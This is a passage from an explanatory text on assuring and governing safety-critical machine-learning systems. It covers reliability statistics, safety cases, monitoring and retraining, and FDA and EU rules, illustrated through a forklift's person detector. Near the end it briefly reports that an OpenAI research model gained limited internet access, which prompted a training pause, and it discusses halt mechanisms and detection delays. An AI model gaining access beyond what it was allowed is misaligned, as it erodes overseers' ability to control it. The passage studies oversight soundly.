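An overall test also provides little evidence about rare conditions. Of 6,000 encounters picked at random from ordinary work, only about 180 would involve people crouching, kneeling or leaning. If the detector missed none of them, that would show only that it misses fewer than one in 60, but the limit is three in 1,000. The team therefore has to test each condition separately. It needs 1,000 encounters without a miss for people in those postures, 1,000 for people partly hidden, 300 for people in dim light, and 30,000 for people in full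 view, where the limit is strictest.

### Encounters that don't count

A team can easily overcount its independent trials. Suppose 12 workers each walk in front of a truck 500 times, making 6,000 encounters. If a miss depends mainly on what the worker is wearing, all 500 passes by the same worker give the same result. The team has effectively run 12 trials, and a result with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 22%.

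Reusing a test causes a similar problem. If the team adds the images of a missed person to the training data and repeats the same 6,000 encounters, a clean result may only show that the detector has learned those particular encounters. Each new version needs new encounters, and even then, each further attempt raises the chance that some version passes by luck. If a team tests ten versions, all exactly at the limit, each on a new set of encounters, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes.

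The encounters must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody then knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. The forklift's team will probably use dummies for the most dangerous encounters. Good results with dummies may not carry over to people, so the team should also film real workers in the same poses, with the truck stationary, and check that the detector does equally well on them.

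### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

For the whole protective function, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this limit would take 6 million encounters without a failure, or 3 million hours at two encounters an hour. The warehouse's 20 trucks would need almost 26 years. A manufacturer with 2,000 trucks in service could do it in about three months, but the trucks would have to work among people before this evidence was available.

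Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't settle such cases. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before failing. If engineers ran 10,000 copies continuously, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli were mainly concerned with failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The forklift's target is in the range they call moderate, but testing whether the forklift meets it is already impractical for one warehouse.

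Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one in two, and the chance of a million more is about one in 1,000. Anyone who wants a one-in-two chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours, or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

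Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time had reached 22 times the estimated average time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Common faults show up early. Later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. A detector is likely to follow the same pattern, and retraining it could also create new misses.

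Testing faster than real time helps when inputs are infrequent. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their one-in-a-billion target. A program with one input an hour, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 32 years. The forklift has two encounters an hour, so a computer that replayed each recording in half a second could get through 6 million in 35 days. Collecting 6 million different recordings and establishing the right answer for each would be harder, and replaying them wouldn't test the brakes.

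According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at safety integrity level 4, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. By the rule of three, a continuously operating function at that level would need at least 300 million hours of operation without failure.

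### Adding other kinds of evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference combines tests with confidence that the team already has. Suppose that, before testing, the team is 80% confident that the detector misses at most one person in 20,000, which is ten times better than the limit. Call this better rate ε, the limit p and the starting confidence θ. The method then makes the least favourable assumption that fits this belief, putting the 80% exactly at ε and the other 20% just above p. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the detector meets its limit is at least:

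θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With these numbers, confidence reaches 95% after about 3,500 encounters. Reaching 95% for the whole protective function would still take about 3.5 million encounters, even with an equally strong starting belief. A team that could complete only 6,000 encounters would have to be almost 95% confident in the whole function before it began.

That starting confidence is hard to justify, even for a company with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from no opinion, n successes in n similar projects justify a confidence of only (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will succeed. Eight successes give 90%, provided the projects were truly alike and someone could show that all eight succeeded. Dong and colleagues add that suitable prior knowledge is especially hard to gather for machine learning.

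Testing the parts separately reduces the number of encounters needed far more. The detector needs about 6,000 clean encounters, and the lower scanner, which is allowed to fail in one encounter out of 1,000, needs about 3,000. These roughly 9,000 encounters can replace 6 million only if the two devices fail independently, and the example of the leaning worker shows how wrong that assumption can be. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that engineers usually derive the reliability model from the design, so the model omits whatever the designers forgot.

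Simulation can supply millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage. Dong and colleagues consider it necessary, provided developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and check it against some real tests. Imperfect realism limits what simulation can prove. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, the detector would miss a person in the real warehouse but finds them in simulation because the simulator makes them easier to detect. Then even 6 million clean runs can't support a claim that the real miss rate is below one in 10,000.

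Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input. The forklift's team could prove that the braking controller never releases the brakes while it is receiving a stop signal. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description rather than to the machine in its real surroundings. Proof-checking software has since greatly reduced the risk of mistakes, but the gap between the description and the real machine remains. This gap is worse for the detector because nobody can write a formal description of a person. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that no slight change to the pixels of a particular image makes the network stop detecting the person in it. Dong and colleagues noted in 2022 that the solvers used for such proofs scale poorly to large networks and images.

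Measuring reliability is still worthwhile where it is practical. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. A team that only follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. The forklift's team can practically test the detector against its limit of one in 2,000, so it should.

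### The top of the forklift's safety case

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also records doubts. Some countries legally require safety cases in certain industries, as the UK does for nuclear energy.

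The forklift's top claim might be that the truck is safe enough to carry pallets among people in this warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. "Safe enough" is too vague to test, so the team replaces it with the claim that the truck meets all its safety requirements. This substitution needs its own justification, because a truck can meet every requirement and still be dangerous if one is missing. The team then divides the claim into parts, including these:

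| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete functions:** every function needed to avoid hitting a person has a component and a requirement | Functional decomposition and list of interfaces | No function is responsible for oil on the floor |
| **Controlled failures:** every known failure that could cause a collision has a working control | FMEA, fault tree and a test of each control | The FMEA may lack a row for a posture nobody thought of |
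| **Detector limit:** the detector misses no more than one person in 2,000 | 9,500 staged encounters with one miss | Dummies may be easier to detect than workers |
| **Separate protections:** the scanners rarely fail to react to people the detector misses | Tests of both scanners with people leaning out of shelves | Mist could affect the camera and both scanners |

The argument connects the rows. For example, the calculation of dangerous misses per hour uses the detector's limit and the overlap between protections, but it covers only the functions and failures in the first two rows. The doubt about oil is therefore serious, because it undermines the claim that the list of functions is complete. The team has to add a requirement, such as a floor inspection before each shift, and provide evidence that the inspections happen.

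Confidence also shrinks when the argument depends on several claims all being true. If the team is 95% confident in each of the four claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The detector needs a safety case of its own inside the truck's. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, builds one alongside the development work. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe its six stages, which would look like this for the forklift:

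| Stage | Work on the detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Describe the truck and the warehouse, and take the limit of one miss in 2,000 from the system's safety analysis |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn the limit into terms developers can use, such as a miss rate for each condition and a maximum position error |
| 3. Data management | Write data requirements and collect separate data for training, internal testing and verification |
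| 4. Model learning | Train several detectors, record the design choices and pick one using the internal tests |
| 5. Model verification | Have a separate team test the chosen detector on data the developers have not seen |
| 6. Model deployment | Install it on the truck, run realistic scenarios and log its errors |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a standard argument pattern with the evidence it has collected. If a later stage shows that a requirement isn't met, the team returns to an earlier stage. At stage 3, the team also has to justify the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Checking for completeness would have revealed that the forklift's training data had almost no images from the night shift.

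AMLAS assumes that the limit in stage 1 is correct, and the truck's own safety case has to justify it. If the scanner tends to miss the same people as the detector, the limit of one in 2,000 is too loose, and the team could still complete all six stages with excellent evidence that the detector meets it. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the evidence is difficult and expensive to produce and that teams have to do most of the work by hand.

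The method was designed for models that learn from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a model gathers its own experience, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. Imrie and colleagues therefore adapted AMLAS by replacing the datasets in stage 3 with plans for training, internal testing and verification. They tried the result, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal before its energy runs out:

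| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. This shows why the developers shouldn't see the verification plan. Even the passes are weak evidence. A vehicle that reached its goal only 58% of the time could plausibly score 60.2% in 1,000 trials. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, so an average of 15.9 doesn't show that every mission stayed below it.

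### A reliability estimate for an underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues tried to produce the numerical evidence for a safety case, using a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipes and then docks. Their method estimates how likely the vehicle's neural network is to misclassify the next input:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
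2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in use.
3. Sample inputs from each cell and measure the share the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

They first demonstrated it on points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated failure probability was 0.49%, compared with 1.8% on ordinary test data. The 97.5% upper bound was also about 0.49%, which looks too precise. If the variance in their table is correct, their formula gives about 0.88%. The published bound follows only if the number labelled a variance is a standard deviation.

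Images have far too many possible cells to check them all. For the underwater vehicle, the researchers compressed each image to eight numbers to estimate how common it was, then tested slightly altered copies of randomly chosen images. They compared a normally trained network with one trained on images altered to mislead it. The second network had a lower estimated failure probability, but its average precision on ordinary test images was 0.854, compared with 0.917 for the first. For the docking cage, its average precision was 0.71, compared with 0.91, which makes it a poor choice for a vehicle that has to dock.

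The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. On a standard set of small photographs, the normally trained network got 8.5% of test images wrong, but the method estimated its failure probability at 31.5%. The method assumes that the test images represent real use, and if they do, the test error is already a direct estimate of that probability. Most of the difference probably comes from also assuming that every slight alteration of an image is equally likely, including patterns of noise that no camera would produce.

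The method also handles rare conditions poorly. The image version samples from data that should already reflect real use, then weights each image again by how common it is, so conditions like the forklift's dim aisles would hardly count. In the version with cells, the correct label for any cell without data comes from a vote among the network's own predictions. If the forklift's detector consistently missed crouching workers in orange vests, and the data included none, the vote would be "nobody there" and the method would record no error. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is unreliable where a network performs very badly.

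They also couldn't say whether the vehicle was reliable enough. They suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as the target, but nobody has collected enough data on that performance. Their estimate covers only classification. They leave position, timing and tracking for later work, but the forklift needs all of them to brake in time.

### Templates for AI safety cases

Recent work tries to make safety cases easier to write and to help writers avoid gaps. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, build on Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that adds explicit counter-arguments, called defeaters, to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. They divide a vehicle's safety case into requirements, testing and the period after release, and divide these stages into 15 steps. For each step, they ask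 about people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment, which gives 90 areas to cover.

A grid like this helps a team notice gaps, such as that nobody has checked its annotators' qualifications, but it is weaker evidence that the team has found every hazard. The rate at which the car fails to detect pedestrians would be just one measurement in the grid, even though it matters more than most of the other entries put together.

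Lee and colleagues provide reusable argument structures for situations that older safety cases don't handle well. In these situations, developers may discover what a large model can do only after training it, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, and an outside supplier may update the model without warning. Their examples include an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

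One way to argue that a system is safe enough is to claim that it is no worse than the one it replaces. A company with self-driving forklifts could claim that they hit people no more often than forklifts with human drivers do. This target may be easier to agree on than an absolute one, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed. If human drivers hit one person per million hours, the company would still need about 3 million hours without a collision to support the claim. It would also have to decide whether the human rate was acceptable.

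### Looking for reasons to reject the case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports their claims. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and missed the main dangers. Chen and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, in which teams write the argument to document decisions they have already made.

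Defeaters are meant to counter this. The team writes down each reason a claim might be false, then either answers it with evidence or records it as a risk that a named person has accepted. For the claim about the detector's limit, one defeater is that dummies are easier to detect than workers. If tests with real workers show more misses, the team has to lower its confidence or repeat the staged encounters with better dummies, because another 10,000 encounters with the old ones wouldn't answer the defeater.

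The goal in Assurance 2.0 is that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. The forklift's team couldn't claim this, because a new uniform might overturn its conclusion. The people writing a safety case may also choose defeaters they already know how to answer. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the framework's unsolved problems.

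An independent reviewer has less reason to be lenient about the safety case. AMLAS gives verification to a separate team, and Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check the whole case before approval. Careful reading alone can find mistakes that the authors missed. In the AMLAS-RL paper, the formulas for checking the delivery vehicle mix up the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only with the codes corrected, so this is probably a slip in the text. In a real safety case, a reviewer would have to confirm that.

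Reviewers who see only the finished document are limited to what its authors chose to include. They should also see the failed tests and the rejected versions of the detector, and they should design some of the staged encounters themselves. It would help them to spend a shift in the warehouse, where they might notice people eating lunch seated on an empty pallet, a posture the detector hasn't been tested on.

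## Governing the system after release: monitoring, retraining and withdrawal

The forklift's safety case describes one set of weights in one warehouse on the day of approval. Within a year, the warehouse will have new staff and new goods, and the team will probably want to retrain the detector. Lifecycle governance controls what happens then. The work goes in this order:

1. Record a baseline of the approved data, model, code and settings.
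2. Name the people who may approve a change and the people who may stop the trucks.
3. Watch indicators in service that are tied to the claims in the safety case.
4. Investigate when an indicator crosses its limit, and restrict the trucks in the meantime.
5. Correct the cause, which may mean retraining.
6. Test the changed system and approve it again before release.
7. Retire the component when it can no longer meet its requirements or nobody supports it.

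### The baseline and the people who may change it

A baseline records the exact approved configuration so that anyone can later check whether a truck still matches it. *RAD-AI* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a template for documenting software that contains AI. For each model, the template includes the version, the training settings, the main test measure with its pass mark, the owner, the date of the last training, and a hash of the training data. A hash is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters a single image.

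The forklift's team should also record the settings and code used with the model's weights, such as the reporting threshold and the image-resizing code, because a change to either can make the truck fail to detect people more often.

The template also calls for a rollback policy, which covers when to go back to an earlier version and how many versions to keep. Going back is safe only if the rest of the truck still works with the old version. If the path predictor has learned to correct the new detector's errors, the team has to restore the old predictor along with the old detector.

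Far more people should be able to stop the trucks than to change or restart them. Any worker can press a truck's stop button, and a shift supervisor can take the whole fleet out of service, but only a named safety manager can approve a new detector or send the fleet back to work. That manager shouldn't also be responsible for delivery targets, because a stopped fleet will miss them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for companies that develop models such as large language models, divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this part of the code and relates it to practice in other safety-critical industries. The roles would also suit a forklift maker:

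| Role in the code | Possible holder at the forklift maker |
|---|---|
| Risk ownership | The head of the truck division, who has to keep the risk within its limits |
| Risk support and monitoring | The safety manager, who watches the indicators and challenges the owner's decisions |
| Risk assurance | An internal auditor or outside assessor, who checks whether the controls work |
| Risk oversight | A board committee, which supervises the other three |

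The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This matters because an auditor who can't get the test recordings can only check the developers' summary of them.

### Indicators tied to the safety case

Each indicator should reveal that a particular claim in the safety case may no longer be true. For the forklift, an illustrative set might be:

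| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The list of functions is complete | A near miss that no row of the FMEA explains | Add the missing function or failure mode |
| Known failures have working controls | Brake pressure takes over 150 milliseconds at the start-up check | Keep that truck out of service |
| The detector misses at most one person in 2,000 | Misses found in recordings from the trucks | Lower the speed cap and investigate |
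| The scanners rarely miss the same people as the detector | Any person whom the detector and the scanners all missed | Stop the fleet |
| The mix of conditions matches the test plan | The share of encounters in dim light or with partly hidden people | Recalculate the average miss rate |

The last row covers monitoring for drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or error rate. DiBona and Merrifield (2025), in *A Systems Approach for Governable & Sustainable AI*, describe monitoring at the defence company Lockheed Martin that compares a model's performance and surroundings with its training, validation and stated assumptions. In one of their examples, a model labels two images with the same confidence, 0.85, but a conventional check rates the quality of the first at 0.95 and the second at 0.35, so the model's confidence doesn't show that its second answer is unreliable.

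Changes in the inputs are easy to measure because the team doesn't need to know the correct outputs. In an example from Larsen and Moghaddam, other components switch to a fallback within two hours if at least three input measurements shift by more than two standard deviations for over 12 hours. On the forklift, an alarm like this could go off when the warehouse installs brighter lamps, which may do no harm. It could also fail to go off when a few workers get orange vests. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't start retraining automatically.

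Misses are harder to count because the detector keeps no record of people it didn't find. Whenever a scanner stops the truck, a reviewer can check the recording to see whether the detector had reported the person. These checks can't reveal people whom all the devices missed, so reviewers also need to watch a random sample of ordinary driving.

The fleet of 20 trucks has about 19,200 encounters in 30 days. A detector with a miss rate exactly at the limit would miss about 10 people in that period, and one with twice that rate would miss about 19. If the team could count every miss and investigated whenever the 30-day count reached 16, it would have a false alarm about once every two years and would catch a doubled miss rate in about four months out of five. Someone should also review each miss on the day it is discovered, because a month is too long to wait when the mistake could be fatal.

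### A retraining decision

Suppose the reviewers find that the detector misses 0.10% of people, twice its limit. They trace most of the problem to a new line of tall goods that hides workers. The safety manager caps the trucks at 1 metre per second, and the team retrains the detector with pictures of the new stacks. To keep the dataset manageable, the team drops some older images, including last winter's pictures from the loading dock.

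The new detector misses only 0.05%, which is just within the limit. But people who come in from the loading dock on wet days wear rain capes, and they make up 1% of all encounters. In every 100,000 encounters, the illustrative figures are:

| Person | Encounters | Old detector misses | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a rain cape | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 30 (3%) |
| Anyone else | 99,000 | 99 (0.1%) | 20 (0.02%) |
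| All | 100,000 | 100 (0.10%) | 50 (0.05%) |

The overall miss rate fell despite the problem with capes because capes are rare. The new detector misses 29 more people in capes than the old one but 79 fewer other people, so the total halves. On a wet morning when half the people near the dock wear capes, it would miss 1.5% of everyone there, 15 times the old rate. It misses more people overall than the old detector when people in capes make up more than about 2.7% of encounters. The truck's two scanners together fail to react to about one person in 2,000. If their misses are independent of the detector's, the truck would fail to stop in time in about 15 of every million encounters with a person in a cape, 30 times the limit for the whole protective function.

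The re-approval test (step 6) should catch this by reporting results for each condition. If the test plan covers rain capes, 100 staged encounters with them would have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. Otherwise, the team can still run both detectors on the same recordings and watch every case that the old one got right and the new one got wrong. In a random test of 20,000 encounters, the new detector would miss about ten people, about six of them in capes. Anyone watching those ten clips would see the pattern in a few minutes, even if they hadn't thought of capes beforehand.

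A shadow trial provides another chance to find the problem. The new detector runs on the trucks and records its outputs, while the old one still controls the brakes. The fleet encounters an average of about six people in capes a day, so the new detector would miss one roughly every five days. In a dry August it might miss none, so the trial has to include wet weather.

The safety manager should refuse this release, even though it meets the overall limit. The team can restore the winter images and retrain while the trucks keep to their lower speed. The team could also run both detectors and stop the truck if either reports a person. Together, the detectors would miss at most 21 people in 100,000, because in each row they would miss no more than the better detector does alone. Running both would need more computing power and cause more needless stops, and the team would have to check that the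 system still responds in time.

### How much old evidence still counts

The team had tested the old detector in 9,500 staged encounters with one miss. Those results don't directly show how often the new detector misses people. Retraining on a few thousand new images can alter the whole network, so a small change to the training data doesn't justify a small test. Comparing the two detectors directly takes as many encounters as a fresh test. The team needs about 6,000 in which the new detector misses nobody the old one found to show that it loses fewer than one in 2,000 of those people.

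Much of the other evidence survives:

- The valve timings and the scanners' own tests still count in full, because nothing there has changed. The team has to measure again how often the scanners miss the same people as the detector.
- The team can replay recordings of the staged encounters through the new detector, up to the point where the truck began to brake. They count as a fresh test only if nobody used them to train or choose it.
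- Field records still show how often each condition occurs, though not how the new detector handles it.
- The FMEA's failure modes still apply, but the team has to review the causes that involve training data.

The company's record of careful work adds little here, because the team that dropped the winter images may have been following its usual process.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

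Medical-device makers also retrain their models. In the United States, a significant change to a device ordinarily requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a predetermined change control plan lets a maker get approval for specified future changes along with the device itself. The current final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August. The FDA's January webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), presented an earlier final version.

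A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the method the maker will use to develop, validate and implement them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The maker then needs no new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA guidance also addresses labelling, quality systems and when a modification still requires a new submission.

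The planned changes have to be specific enough to test, and the device has to keep its intended use. For example, a plan might let a maker retrain a model that finds strokes in brain scans so that it misses fewer of them, or extend it to another manufacturer's scanner, but it wouldn't let the maker turn the model into a tool for diagnosing tumours. The maker can't release a retrained model under the plan if it fails the plan's tests.

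The protection therefore depends on those tests. Under a plan that required only an overall miss rate of 0.05%, the forklift's maker could release the detector that misses rain capes without asking anyone. A plan that also limited misses in each condition could block the release, but only if somebody had listed capes as a condition or the test compared the two detectors case by case. Reviewers should spend most of their effort on the pass marks and test data, since they won't see each new version.

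FDA has been slower to finish its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It issued a draft in January 2025, which the accompanying notice said covered design, development, deployment and maintenance. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that Michelle Tarver, the head of FDA's device centre, still planned to issue a final version, which is on the agency's lower-priority B-list. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. At that point, makers had final advice on planning a change but only draft advice on the monitoring that would show whether they needed one. FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on subjects including monitoring after sale.

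### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns several of the seven steps into legal duties for high-risk systems. As the European Commission's *AI Act* explains, these include AI-based safety components of products, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The main duties of the company that supplies the system are:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, using what monitoring in the field reveals.
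- **Quality management (Article 17):** keep written procedures for design, testing, data and changes, and state who is accountable.
- **Logs (Article 19):** keep the system's automatic records, normally for at least six months.
- **Monitoring after sale (Article 72):** collect and analyse performance data under a written plan.
- **Serious incidents (Article 73):** report them to the authorities, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died.

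A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product complies with the law. For systems that keep learning in service, the Act exempts changes that the supplier specified in the first assessment. This exemption is similar to the American change control plan.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

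| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's stated reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The law also replaced the planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027.

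The transitional rules could discourage useful updates. If a company sells the first unit of a medical scanner before August 2028, it can keep selling that scanner without meeting the new duties, but all of them apply once the design changes significantly. A maker that finds its AI model often misdiagnoses a group of patients would then have a financial reason not to correct the model, unless it can show that the correction isn't a significant change.

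### The dispute over machinery

The Omnibus also exempted machinery, including forklifts, from direct application of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents.

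Industry groups had complained of having to satisfy two sets of rules for the same machine. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* described a "double or even triple layer of regulation" and gave AI safety functions in machinery as an example. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), the change will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. This estimate relies on a report from another industry association.

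Trade unions dispute that the rules were duplicated. industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that the Act already let companies combine its requirements with existing product checks. The union asked for a binding guarantee that protection would not fall, and for an assessment of the effect on workers' safety. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) objected that machinery would escape closer scrutiny. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" and imagine a warehouse forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why.

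The move makes little difference before August 2028, because the same law postponed the duties for other products to that date. The unions' concern is stronger after that, because the AI Act's duties will apply automatically to medical devices and toys, while the rules for forklifts will depend on the Commission finishing the new requirements on time and leaving nothing out. The law partly meets the request for a guarantee, since it requires the Commission to ensure protection "consistent with" the Act. The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, so Ståhl and Romani overstate the gap when they write that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. However, a manufacturer could argue that this requirement doesn't cover a frozen detector, because it doesn't evolve.

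The unions also feared a narrower definition of "safety component". The final version covers any component intended to reduce risks to people or property, and any whose failure endangers them. According to the law's introduction, a system intended solely for efficiency or convenience doesn't perform a safety function. The forklift's detector is clearly covered, but coverage of its route planner, which keeps trucks out of busy aisles, is less certain. The maker could describe the planner as a time-saving tool, and a regulator would then have to show that its failure puts people in danger.

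### Waymo's school-bus recall

After fixing a fault, a team has to show that the fix works in service. Vehicles generally may not pass a school bus that is stopped with its red lights flashing, but Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes did. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

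Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice about a defect and didn't require the cars to return to a workshop. But bus cameras in Austin recorded more illegal passes after the update, including some in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board then opened its own investigation. It found that in one January case, the car had stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

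The recall established that the cars had the new software, which is much easier to verify than whether they now stop. There were 20 passes in about 15 weeks, or roughly 1.3 a week, so even if an update made no difference, about one week in four would have none. Ruling out no improvement with 95% confidence would take more than two weeks of normal school traffic without a pass, and the Christmas holidays wouldn't count because the buses weren't running. Showing a large improvement would take longer.

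A company can collect this evidence without waiting for children to get off buses, by replaying the recorded failures and staging new encounters with different buses and lighting. It can also state beforehand how many failures it would accept. It should test the remote workers as well, since retraining the car's network wouldn't correct their answers. A useful rule for the forklift would be to keep the restriction in place until the fix has passed such a test. Austin's school district asked Waymo for a similar restriction, a pause while children were travelling to and from school, but the company declined. Waymo could point out that the passes had injured nobody, but the absence of past injuries doesn't show that the fault is gone.

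### Staged reviews at OpenAI

Governance of general-purpose AI models has to start before release, because a model can cause harm during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's released models and, for some risks, models it uses internally. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU code. By August, the company considered its older safety rules, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

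In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes stricter controls. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI adopted these measures after it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

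The staged reviews are like approving the forklift first for an empty hall, then for an aisle with trained staff, and only then for ordinary work. Each stage should produce evidence for the next without exposing many people to the risk. The halt mechanism is also valuable, but the 35 seconds it takes to stop the system begin only when somebody gives the order. If monitoring takes an hour to reveal a problem, the model can act for an hour and 35 seconds. OpenAI should test how quickly its staff notice a planted problem as well as how quickly the system stops.

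### Does governance produce safety or paperwork?

Critics object that procedures like these mainly produce documents. Larsen and Moghaddam's evaluation unintentionally illustrates the concern. Six software architects rated how well different templates covered the AI Act's documentation requirements, and their average rating was about 36% for a standard template and 93% for Larsen and Moghaddam's. A company could achieve that improvement without preventing any accidents. The Nimrod aircraft crash also showed that people can complete a safety case while missing the main dangers.

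Some governance bodies change what companies do. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety committee. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had often asked for more data before its final review. The campaign calls this limited evidence. It shows that the committee used its power, but not that the delayed models were safer at release. The autumn pause is also limited evidence, because OpenAI stopped training only after the model had gained internet access.

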